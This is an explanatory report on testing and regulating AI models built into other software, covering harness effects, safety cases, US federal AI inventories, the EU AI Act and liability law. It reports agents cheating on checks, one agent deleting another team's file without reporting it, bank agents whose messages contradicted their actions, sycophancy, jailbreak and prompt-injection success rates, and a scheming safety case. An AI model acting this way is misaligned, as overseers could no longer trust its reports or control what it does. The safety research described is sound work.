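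Older business software often has strict rules of this sort because its developers built it for one purpose. A payroll program that can pay only people on the staff list will reject a model's request to pay anyone else, however the request is worded. The shop can add similar rules to its own program. Its database can reject a refund larger than the price the customer paid, much as its payment system already rejects a repeated refund. Both checks work without detecting hostile messages or determining why the model made the request.

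Such rules also block some reasonable requests. If a faulty kettle scalds a customer, the shop may want to pay the customer more than the kettle cost, and a manager would have to make that payment separately. The kettle maker could likewise reject claims for more kettles than the shop has bought. That would stop the shop's agent from claiming for 500 kettles that don't exist, but not from claiming for a real kettle that was never cracked.

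## Should a safety assessment test the model or the whole product?

Suppose a shop's AI model would agree to refund £5,000 for a £34 kettle, but the shop's database rejects any refund larger than the price the customer paid. The same model could overpay in a program without that rule. Testing the model alone would show that it agrees to such refunds, and testing the shop's whole program would show that it never overpays. Both results would be correct. Engineers who study accidents mostly want tests of the whole product, while most published safety scores for AI come from tests of a model on its own.

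### Why accident researchers look at the whole arrangement

*Systems safety* is the branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the way parts, people and rules work together. Its best-known author, Nancy Leveson of MIT, argues that an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software mistook the sensors' signal for a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Neither the sensors nor the software broke, so testing them separately could easily have missed the problem.

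Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that a responsible developer needs a model's scores for bias, alignment or resistance to attack, but that these scores describe a component and don't establish that a product is safe. Citing Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher who has applied Leveson's ideas to AI, they also argue that many AI safety methods confuse safety with better performance and leave front-line developers or customers responsible for the rest.

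A component that worked well in one product can be unsafe in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 and told regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for more than a year. A shop that accepts a model only because it worked well for another shop makes a similar inference, with much less at stake.

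*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) separates safety from alignment. Alignment means designing an AI system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf treats this as one more requirement for what the system should do. Safety means preventing harm to people, property or the environment, including harm from a system that does exactly what its makers wanted. For example, a shop's customer support program could settle every complaint quickly and politely, as the shop intended, and in doing so close reports of a dangerous kettle fault before the manufacturer saw them.

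Khlaaf also argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model in the abstract, because it has too many possible uses. Makers of self-driving cars deal with a similar problem by defining an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car is designed to work. The shop could do the same by limiting its program to complaints in English about kitchen goods, with refunds of up to £20. A message in Portuguese about a burn would then go to a person.

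Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. That seems too strong, because some dangers can arise with very little software around the model.

### Knowledge and habits that travel with the model

A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon could do so through a chat window, a homework program or a shop's complaint form, unless something blocks the answer. The shop would probably never think to test for this, and its staff couldn't judge the answers. A specialist team can test the model once, and the makers of thousands of products can use the result. The security company Gray Swan includes such tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. A single attempt to get past the safeguards against biological misuse worked 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time on Gemini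 4 Neon.

A model's faults can also carry over into the products built on it. One such fault is *reward hacking*, in which a model passes a check without doing the task properly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models opportunities to do this by skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that mark their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's version, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

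The table gives some of the results, from Gray Swan, Faisal and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

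The highest cheating rate, 62.8%, is almost 80 times the lowest, 0.8%, and even models from the same company differ greatly. The scenarios deliberately offer a chance to cheat, so the rates for ordinary tasks should be lower. But Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that agents meet such chances many times a day. If an agent had 20 chances a day, it would cheat about once every six days at the lowest rate and more than 12 times a day at the highest.

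Gray Swan thinks models often learn to cheat in training, when they receive a reward for passing a check and find a way to pass it without doing the task as intended. An Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If training causes the cheating, every product that uses the model starts with the problem, and each developer has to block it separately. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that this matters most to companies that download an open model and run it themselves, because they need to know it behaves reasonably by default.

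A model that does well on one danger may do less well on another. Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting instructions hidden in other people's text, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. The worst, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, gave way 94.3% of the time. But Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top seven models for not cheating, which were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

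Even these "model" tests depend on other software. An agent can't delete a file unless a harness runs the command, so each cheating rate applies to a model running in one of Gray Swan's set-ups. To find out how much the harness affects safety, researchers have to test the same model in different harnesses.

### The same questions in four set-ups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did this with six leading models from February 2026. The questions came from four public tests, which measure whether a model gives biased answers, repeats common falsehoods, agrees with whatever the user believes, or refuses the wrong requests. Each model answered every question in four ways:

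- directly, with no harness beyond a single call
- in a loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad
- with a second copy of the model criticising its first answer
- by *map-reduce*, in which the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers them separately and combines the results

Gringras registered the plan before collecting the data and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, 75.1% in the loop and 75.0% with a critic. Map-reduce lowered the figure to 68.6%, or about one additional unsafe answer in every 14 answers. The harness explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, and the choice of test explained 15.1%.

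Individual models behaved very differently. This table shows how often five of them resisted agreeing with the user on the test of *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Gringras left out Gemini because its answers came from a different version of the model.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
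| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

A developer who moved from direct calls to map-reduce would therefore make Opus much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so.

Much of the overall drop under map-reduce occurred because most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the harness usually left out the answer options when it split them into smaller questions. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and common falsehoods. Opus answered 189 of them safely when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Llama 4 fell from 158 to 143 under map-reduce and stayed at 143 with the options restored. The repair would look complete to a developer who tested it only with Opus.

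The form of the question also affected the scores. In a separate test of five models, asking the sycophancy questions as open questions instead of multiple choice raised the share of independent answers from 33.7% to 53.3%. GPT-5.2 scored best on multiple choice and Opus on open questions. Some of this gap may come from the marking, because software scored the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the open ones. But the shop's customers don't give the model a list of possible replies, so a multiple-choice score may be a poor guide to how it will answer them.

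The small effect of the tool loop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the loop runs, and the rest were much like direct answers. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also built most of the test software, although map-reduce still produced a 5.6-point drop when its results were left out. A more basic limit is that the test questions only required answers, whereas the shop's program can also make payments.

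### Actions in a simulated bank

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested models that could cancel a loan, refund a fee, block a card or hold a transfer at a simulated bank. The bank's 40-section manual paraphrased EU rules on loans, payments, investments, privacy and money laundering. Huyut chose four models that a bank could run on its own computers and put each through 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses, for 3,120 conversations in total.

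The pipeline harness looked up the customer's details in advance and prompted the model for a decision. The tool loop let the model look things up, with the whole manual in its instructions. "Search" was the same loop, except that the model had to search for the relevant part of the manual. "History" added 80 harmless entries from the customer's past, and "reviewer" had another copy of the model approve or block each action and message. Ordinary code then marked a conversation as correct if the model did everything the manual required and nothing it forbade.

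| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gemma 4 31B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 88.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| Tool loop | 84.6% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Search | 89.7% | 87.8% | 82.1% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| History | 85.9% | 87.8% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Reviewer | 92.9% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Spread in points | 8.3 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

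The averages in the last column are close, but Qwen's results varied by 11.5 points across harnesses, or 18 of the 156 cases. It was the best of the four models with a reviewer and the worst when it had to search for the policy. The harness made no detectable difference to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Huyut tested whether the harness effects differ from model to model. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the effect depends on the model is suggestive but not firm. The harness effect within Qwen is much less likely to be due to chance.

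Adding a reviewer to the tool loop cut the share of conversations with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the models refuse more permitted requests, though the loop then used about 1.8 times as much input text. The reviewer didn't help with the 14-day limit for cancelling a loan. The models got about two-thirds of those cases right with or without it, probably because it miscounted the days in the same way they did. Ordinary code can count days exactly, so a bank that found this problem in testing could fix it cheaply.

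In 26% of the 287 conversations with a violation, the agent's message contradicted what it had just done. Typically it cancelled a loan after the deadline, and when the customer asked for an exception, it replied that the deadline had passed and it couldn't cancel. Somebody checking only the conversations would have recorded a correct refusal. This was most common in the pipeline, where the model wrote its list of actions before its message. In several cases, the model corrected its date error halfway through the message, but the cancellation was already on the list.

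The 26% is approximate. Two models judged which messages were denials, and Huyut checked 100 conversations by hand. The customer's second message was also scripted as though the agent had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials. The rates may differ in a real bank. The models were of moderate size and had step-by-step reasoning turned off. The simulated bank also carried out every action they requested, while a real bank's software might reject a late cancellation.

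### Why a small average can hide a large effect

Both experiments found large differences between harnesses for some models but small average differences between most harnesses, partly because gains and losses cancelled out. On the sycophancy test, Llama 4's gain of 18.8 points more than made up for Opus's loss of 16.8, and the average for all five models moved by only 0.4. That average would describe a company that used all five models equally, but a shop usually installs one model in one harness. The averages are more useful to a regulator, for example, who wants a rough idea of what happens across many products.

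The 0.5% figure also sounds smaller than it is, because it is a share of variation, not a number of percentage points. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so if about 74% are safe, the variance of single answers is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The averages for Gringras's four set-ups have a variance of about 0.0009, which is a little under 0.5% of 0.19, even though map-reduce was 7 percentage points worse than direct calls. Most of the remaining variation comes from the models, the tests and the individual questions.

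Suppose the shop sends half its refunds through a harness that gets 5% of them wrong and half through one that gets 12% wrong. The choice of harness would explain only about 1.6% of the variation in whether a refund was right, but switching entirely to the better one would prevent 35 errors per thousand refunds.

The choice of test explains 15.1% of the variation partly because the tests differ so much in difficulty. When asked directly, the models gave safe answers to 90.8% of the bias questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. The shop can change its harness, but choosing an easier test wouldn't make its product safer.

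A shop can use model tests to rule out bad models, but it should decide whether to release its product by testing the product itself. The largest harness effect in either experiment was about 38 points, on DeepSeek V3.2's truthfulness score. Most harness changes probably wouldn't erase the 62-point gap between the best and worst models for cheating, but they might erase the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%.

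### Defining what the assessment covers

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. The shop might claim that nobody can use its support program to take money they aren't owed. The argument could be that every refund needs a real order, a price from the database and a request that the payment system hasn't already paid. The evidence would be tests of those checks.

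Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise the clear argument but say they couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the trained network alone or the network with its harness, long-term memory, tools and guardrails.

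A safety assessment's conclusion could depend on whether it tests the model or the whole product. A model that starts each conversation afresh would have trouble carrying out a secret plan over several weeks, but it might manage if the software around it let it keep notes. The reviewers also couldn't tell how far "internal deployment" extended. It might mean a few research teams, or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Gmail and Maps.

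Severe harm may not require stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure required concealment, because the faulty software had direct access to important systems and the ordinary controls failed. A test of a model alone can't show what access a company will later give it.

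### From the configuration to the payment records

The shop can avoid the problem over the word "model" by first writing down the exact configuration it uses, including version numbers. The description should also include the database rule that limits refunds, the staff who approve exceptions and the kinds of complaint the program may handle.

The next step is to list possible harms and how each could happen. Khlaaf calls a condition that can lead to harm a *hazard*, and assesses *risk* by how likely and how severe the harm would be. One hazard at the shop is that the program can pay a refund without anyone checking it first. It might pay one wrongly because a complaint contains hidden instructions, because the model picks the wrong order, or because an old returns policy is still in the search results. DeepMind's reviewers recommend that outsiders write their own list and compare it with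 the developer's. At the shop, somebody who didn't build the program could probably do this in an afternoon.

The list shows which published tests the shop can reuse and which tests it has to run itself.

| Question | Who should test it |
|---|---|
| Will the model help somebody make a weapon? | The model's maker or a specialist, for each version |
| Does the model cheat when it has tools? | A specialist, then the shop |
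| Does it obey instructions hidden in a complaint? | A specialist, then the shop |
| Does the search find the current returns policy? | The shop |
| Can a refund exceed the price paid? | The shop |
| Do staff notice when the program is wrong? | The shop, once staff are using it |

A published result is useful only if it covers the same version of the model and a reasonably similar use. The shop should also look at the separate scores rather than one overall safety number. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a number at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.88, which is too uncertain to base a release decision on.

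The shop then has to run its complete program on test complaints, connected to a copy of the payment system. Huyut's results are a good reason to score these tests from the payment records and not from the replies to customers. The shop could run the tests once with the database's refund rules on, to measure how much harm the product would do today, and once with them off, to measure how much the shop depends on those rules. If the model requests 40 excessive refunds in 1,000 complaints and the rules block them all, the program is safe in that respect, but a mistake in the rules could become very expensive.

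### The Epic sepsis predictor

Tests before release can't establish how a product will work with a particular organisation's people and data. Hospitals found this with a predictor built into patient record software from Epic, which supplies many American hospitals. The predictor estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and could alert staff when the estimate was high.

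Epic had measured the predictor's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic's figures were between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study of 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold in the range Epic recommended, the predictor would have raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

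The two groups of researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic's definition depended partly on when doctors began treatment, and the predictor's inputs included orders for antibiotics. The predictor could therefore get credit for flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, which is of little use. A hospital could find this out only by comparing the alerts with what its staff already knew.

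Epic released a new version in 2022 with a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results don't cover that version, and one hospital's results with its trained copy may not apply to another's.

The shop can do a local check by running its program on new complaints for a few weeks, without letting it pay anyone, and comparing its decisions with the staff's. The shop should also find out whether the program helps. If the program flags only the complaints that staff would have treated as urgent anyway, it may be accurate but add nothing.

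### When to test again

The sepsis predictor also shows that test results can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. In a study of 24 American hospitals that used it, daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020.

With language models, the software often changes too. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update its model without giving the product's owner a say, so evidence about the old configuration may no longer apply. DeepMind's reviewers recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and what would end its validity sooner. The shop should test again when the model version changes, when it adds a tool or raises the refund limit, and when its customers change, such as when it starts selling in Portugal. It shouldn't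 need another test just because the complaint form has a new colour.

### How many trials are enough

If the shop tests 300 complaints and the program makes no forbidden payments, its true failure rate could still be close to 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 independent trials without a failure would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. If the program handled 500 requests a day, that rate would mean about five forbidden payments a day. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, so lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

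Suppose the company that supplies the support program offers five models, four harnesses and three sets of permissions. Testing each of the 60 possible configurations 300 times would take 18,000 trials, and adding a sixth model would require another 3,600. If every configuration had a true failure rate of 1%, about three of the 60 would still pass by luck.

The supplier can reduce this work by putting exact rules in ordinary code. If every configuration uses the same code to enforce the refund limit, that code does the same thing whichever model makes the request. Developers can therefore test it thoroughly once, with amounts just below, at and just above the limit. They would still need repeated trials for decisions that depend on a model's judgement, such as whether a crack counts as damage.

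Short tests can also screen for large problems. If a new combination failed 10% of the time, 50 trials would have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one failure. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance would be only about 40%, so the supplier would still need longer tests of the configurations it planned to sell. Random complaints are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the one message that works, so the supplier would need people who try to break the program.

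Product trials are least useful for very rare and very severe harms. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million requests would take about three million trials without one. A shop that uses AI in its complaint form, for example, will not run that many to check whether the form could help someone make a weapon. A specialist can learn far more by asking the model directly for that kind of help in a few hundred different ways.

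## Who can see AI inside other software, and who answers for it?

A shop owner who rents support software can easily miss an AI model that the supplier has added to it, and so can regulators. The US federal government is a useful test case for how well anyone can keep track of such additions, because it buys almost every kind of software and its agencies must publish lists of the AI they use.

### What federal agencies count

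The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (April 2025) sets rules for federal agencies that buy AI. It covers AI that a supplier has integrated into another system, but excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". To be excluded, a product must be widely available to the public and have substantial uses other than AI. A word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but probably not if an agency bought it mainly for its AI.

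The exemption spares agencies a special purchasing process for every office program, but it depends on how common a product is, not on how much harm its AI could do. Suppose an agency uses an exempt word processor to summarise appeals from people who were refused benefits, and one summary leaves out the applicant's main argument. The purchasing rules wouldn't cover the program, but a companion memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, might still cover how the agency uses it. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies only to the functions of a system that contain or rely on AI. In a program like the shop's, these would include the model's classification of a kettle as damaged and probably the refund that depends on it.

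Agencies must also report their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* includes embedded AI and advises agencies to report a use if they are unsure whether to. But OMB considers it "impracticable" to report every use of off-the-shelf software individually, so agencies can report 20 common uses together. These include drafting documents, writing code, sorting help-desk tickets, managing computer security and unlocking phones by face. An agency can list such a use once even if many of its offices have it. Any use the agency judges "high-impact", meaning it could significantly affect people, still needs its own entry.

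OMB released the combined results on 14 April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) says 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were in operation or in trials. It gives a 2024 total of 1,757, which makes the increase 105%. But FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at nearly 70%, which fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

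Even the lower figure overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, and that growth makes up more than a quarter of the government-wide increase from 2,133. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, partly by adding research projects, and that its use of AI had not changed much. The total also includes projects that agencies haven't started or have retired, and it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

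The high-impact label is also uncertain. In April 2026, agencies had to bring certain high-impact uses into line with minimum safety practices or stop them. FedScoop reports that several agencies edited their lists around that time, and some removed the label from particular uses. They may have been correcting mistakes, but removing the label also removes the duty to follow those practices, which gives agencies a reason to interpret "high-impact" narrowly.

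OMB's form has fields for the supplier's name and the data behind the model, but none for the model's name or version. If researchers found a serious fault in one version of a model, officials couldn't use the inventory to find every agency that relied on it.

### What the makers of agents disclose

Companies publish little about the safety of the agents they sell. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for public information about 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They asked eight safety questions about each agent, such as whether anyone outside the company had tested it, and found no public answer to 135 of the 240.

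| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety questions without a public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Agents in business software | 13 | 66% |

The agents in business software, the kind closest to the shop's program, had the most gaps. Their makers mostly published certificates for data security and legal compliance, which don't show how often an agent makes a harmful mistake.

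Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. Buyers of an agent built on another company's model would therefore have found, at most, safety results for the model alone. Staufer and colleagues warn that such results can give buyers and regulators false assurance.

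HubSpot, which sells software for marketing and customer service, lets businesses build their own agents from templates. Its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use an agent, and the customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot reported that an outside company had tested the security of its agents, but did not publish the method or the results.

The index covers information that was public at the end of 2025, so some companies may have run tests they kept private. It also leaves out agents built for a single kind of work, such as handling refunds, and their documentation might be better or worse.

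Other people who deal with an agent may not know it is AI. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing this by default. Six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does.

### Who counts as the provider in the EU

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the companies involved. It has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* gives legal certainty as the reason for keeping the two apart. If the shop rents its support program from a software company, the roles are as follows:

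| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| The model's maker | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it |
| The software company | Provider of an AI system | Assess, document and monitor the product, if it is high-risk |
| The shop | Deployer | Follow the instructions and have people oversee the product, if it is high-risk |

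Most duties for AI systems apply only to *high-risk* ones, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. A program that sorts complaints about kettles isn't on the high-risk list. If the program chats with customers, the software company must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

A deployer can become a provider without writing any code. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out three ways this can happen:

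- The shop puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

For example, a manager might start using the shop's general AI office assistant to rank job applicants. The shop would then be the provider of a high-risk system, with duties meant for a software company. The assistant's original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, but would have to give the shop documentation, information about known faults, and enough access to test the system. The original provider can avoid having to give this help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, which would leave the shop responsible for a system it had little means of assessing.

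It is harder to tell when a change to a product counts as a substantial modification. Article 3 of the AI Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A software company that switches to a new model might avoid the label if it planned and assessed the switch in advance. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on this question in June 2026.

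The rules for models also have a gap. A software company might train a general model further on 100,000 old complaints. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new model only if this extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few software companies would come close to that. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that below this threshold, perhaps nobody has to update the model's documentation, even though the extra training may have given the model new biases.

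### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for "stand-alone" high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to an applicant-ranking feature inside personnel software, because the feature counts as "stand-alone" under the Act.

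Products on the market before these dates don't have to meet the new duties until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling that version after the deadline without complying. The regulation doesn't specify whether switching to a new language model counts as a significant change. If it does, software companies will have a reason to keep an old model for as long as its maker supports it, even if a newer one makes fewer mistakes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

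The Omnibus also narrowed the term *safety component*, which helps determine whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a lift, a model that predicts which floor the lift should wait at would normally be exempt, while one that detects a person between the doors would not. The distinction seems sensible, and the exception for dangerous failures stops a company from escaping the rules by calling a dangerous feature a convenience.

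Some dangerous features still fall outside the high-risk category. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Under the Omnibus, an assessment that a product needs only because of its radio doesn't count. A Wi-Fi kettle that uses AI to control when the heat switches off would therefore probably not be high-risk under the Act, although ordinary product safety law would still apply.

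The EU now regulates machinery separately, so most of the AI Act would not apply directly to a robot the shop bought to pack its kettles. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament had wanted to treat all regulated products this way, but the final text does so only for machinery. Machinery manufacturers will have fewer overlapping rules to follow, but a company that supplies the same model for robots and medical devices will have to help its customers comply with two sets of rules.

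The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models. It is now also the sole supervisor of AI systems whose maker belongs to the same undertaking, or business group, as the maker of the model. It would therefore supervise both Google's Gemini model and the Gemini assistant. If a separate software company builds a support program on Gemini, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the program. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems in law enforcement, finance and the courts. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

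When one office supervises both the model and the product, it can more easily investigate a failure that involves both. This arrangement helps least with augmented software, because different companies usually make the model and the product. A national authority that suspects a fault in the support program may need evidence from a model maker it doesn't supervise.

### Hospital records and banks

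Some industries have their own rules for software that helps people make decisions. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services required developers of certified patient record systems to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. These included the tool's purpose, the data behind it, its known limits, its measured accuracy and whether anyone had tested it on outside data. With this information, a hospital considering a sepsis predictor could ask whether the patients in the developer's tests resembled its own.

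The rule applied to tools that the record system's developer supplied, not to those a hospital added from another company. It also required disclosure but set no minimum accuracy, so a developer could comply even if it reported poor results. In December 2025, the department proposed dropping the list as part of a wider cut in regulation. Without the list, a hospital would have to negotiate for the same information in its contract, which a large hospital group could probably do more easily than a rural clinic.

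US bank regulators have long had guidance on *model risk*, the possibility of losses because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. In their 2011 guidance, they expected banks to have people who hadn't built a model check it critically, whether the bank developed the model or bought it. Their new guidance, from April 2026, doesn't cover generative AI.

This exclusion could matter even when generative AI doesn't make the final decision. Suppose a bank's loan software uses a language model to read payslips, then passes the figures to a conventional credit-scoring model. If the language model records an income of $34,000 as $43,000, the scoring model will produce the wrong risk estimate even if it works as designed. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. The bank still has a general duty to operate safely, and its examiners can ask about any software it uses, but the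 bank and its examiners have no shared description of what an adequate check of the language model would involve.

### Who pays when a component causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to claim against the makers of faulty software. It treats software as a product and makes companies liable for defects even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it in national law. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

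Suppose the model in the Wi-Fi kettle fails to switch off the heat, and the customer is scalded. The customer can claim compensation from the kettle maker, and also from the model's maker if the kettle maker chose to build the model in and a defect in the model made the kettle defective. If both companies are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from either one. A model that runs on a remote server can also count as a component if the kettle needs it to perform one of its functions.

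The model's maker has a defence if the defect came from the kettle's design or from the kettle maker's instructions. This defence could be strong for a general-purpose model, because its maker could argue that nobody should use a language model as a kettle's only safety switch, and a court might well agree. It would be much weaker if the model had read the temperature correctly for a year and then stopped doing so after an update.

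A customer would normally struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the customer shows that this is likely.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. If the shop's program wrongly refunds £5,000, the shop can recover the money from its software supplier only if their contract or some other law allows it. The supplier would then need its own claim against the model's maker, whose standard terms may limit its liability.

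### Regulating models, uses or companies

Lawmakers can write rules for models, for particular uses of AI, or for the companies that develop it. The EU regulates both models and uses. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI partly regulates by company, because its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each kind of rule has gaps when the AI is inside other software.

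| Rules for | What they can address | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Knowledge and habits that a model carries into every product | The data, tools and permissions that each product adds |
| Uses | Harm in a known setting, such as hiring or lending | Uses that nobody listed or reported |
| Companies | A developer's security, testing and internal use of AI | Small companies that give a model too much authority |

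Rules for models are efficient because a few models support thousands of products. A regulator that got one maker to fix a dangerous fault could protect people who had never heard of the model. But such rules often depend on how much computing power went into training, which has little to do with what a product can do. A small model with access to a payroll account could do more damage than a much stronger one that only checks spelling.

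Rules that cover uses of AI put the duty closer to the possible harm. A company that sells hiring software knows its product handles job applications, and it can test for discrimination in a way that the model's maker can't. However, a general assistant has no single use. Its supplier can describe it as an office tool while customers use it to rank applicants. Under Article 25, the duties then fall on the customers, who may be small businesses that don't realise they have become providers.

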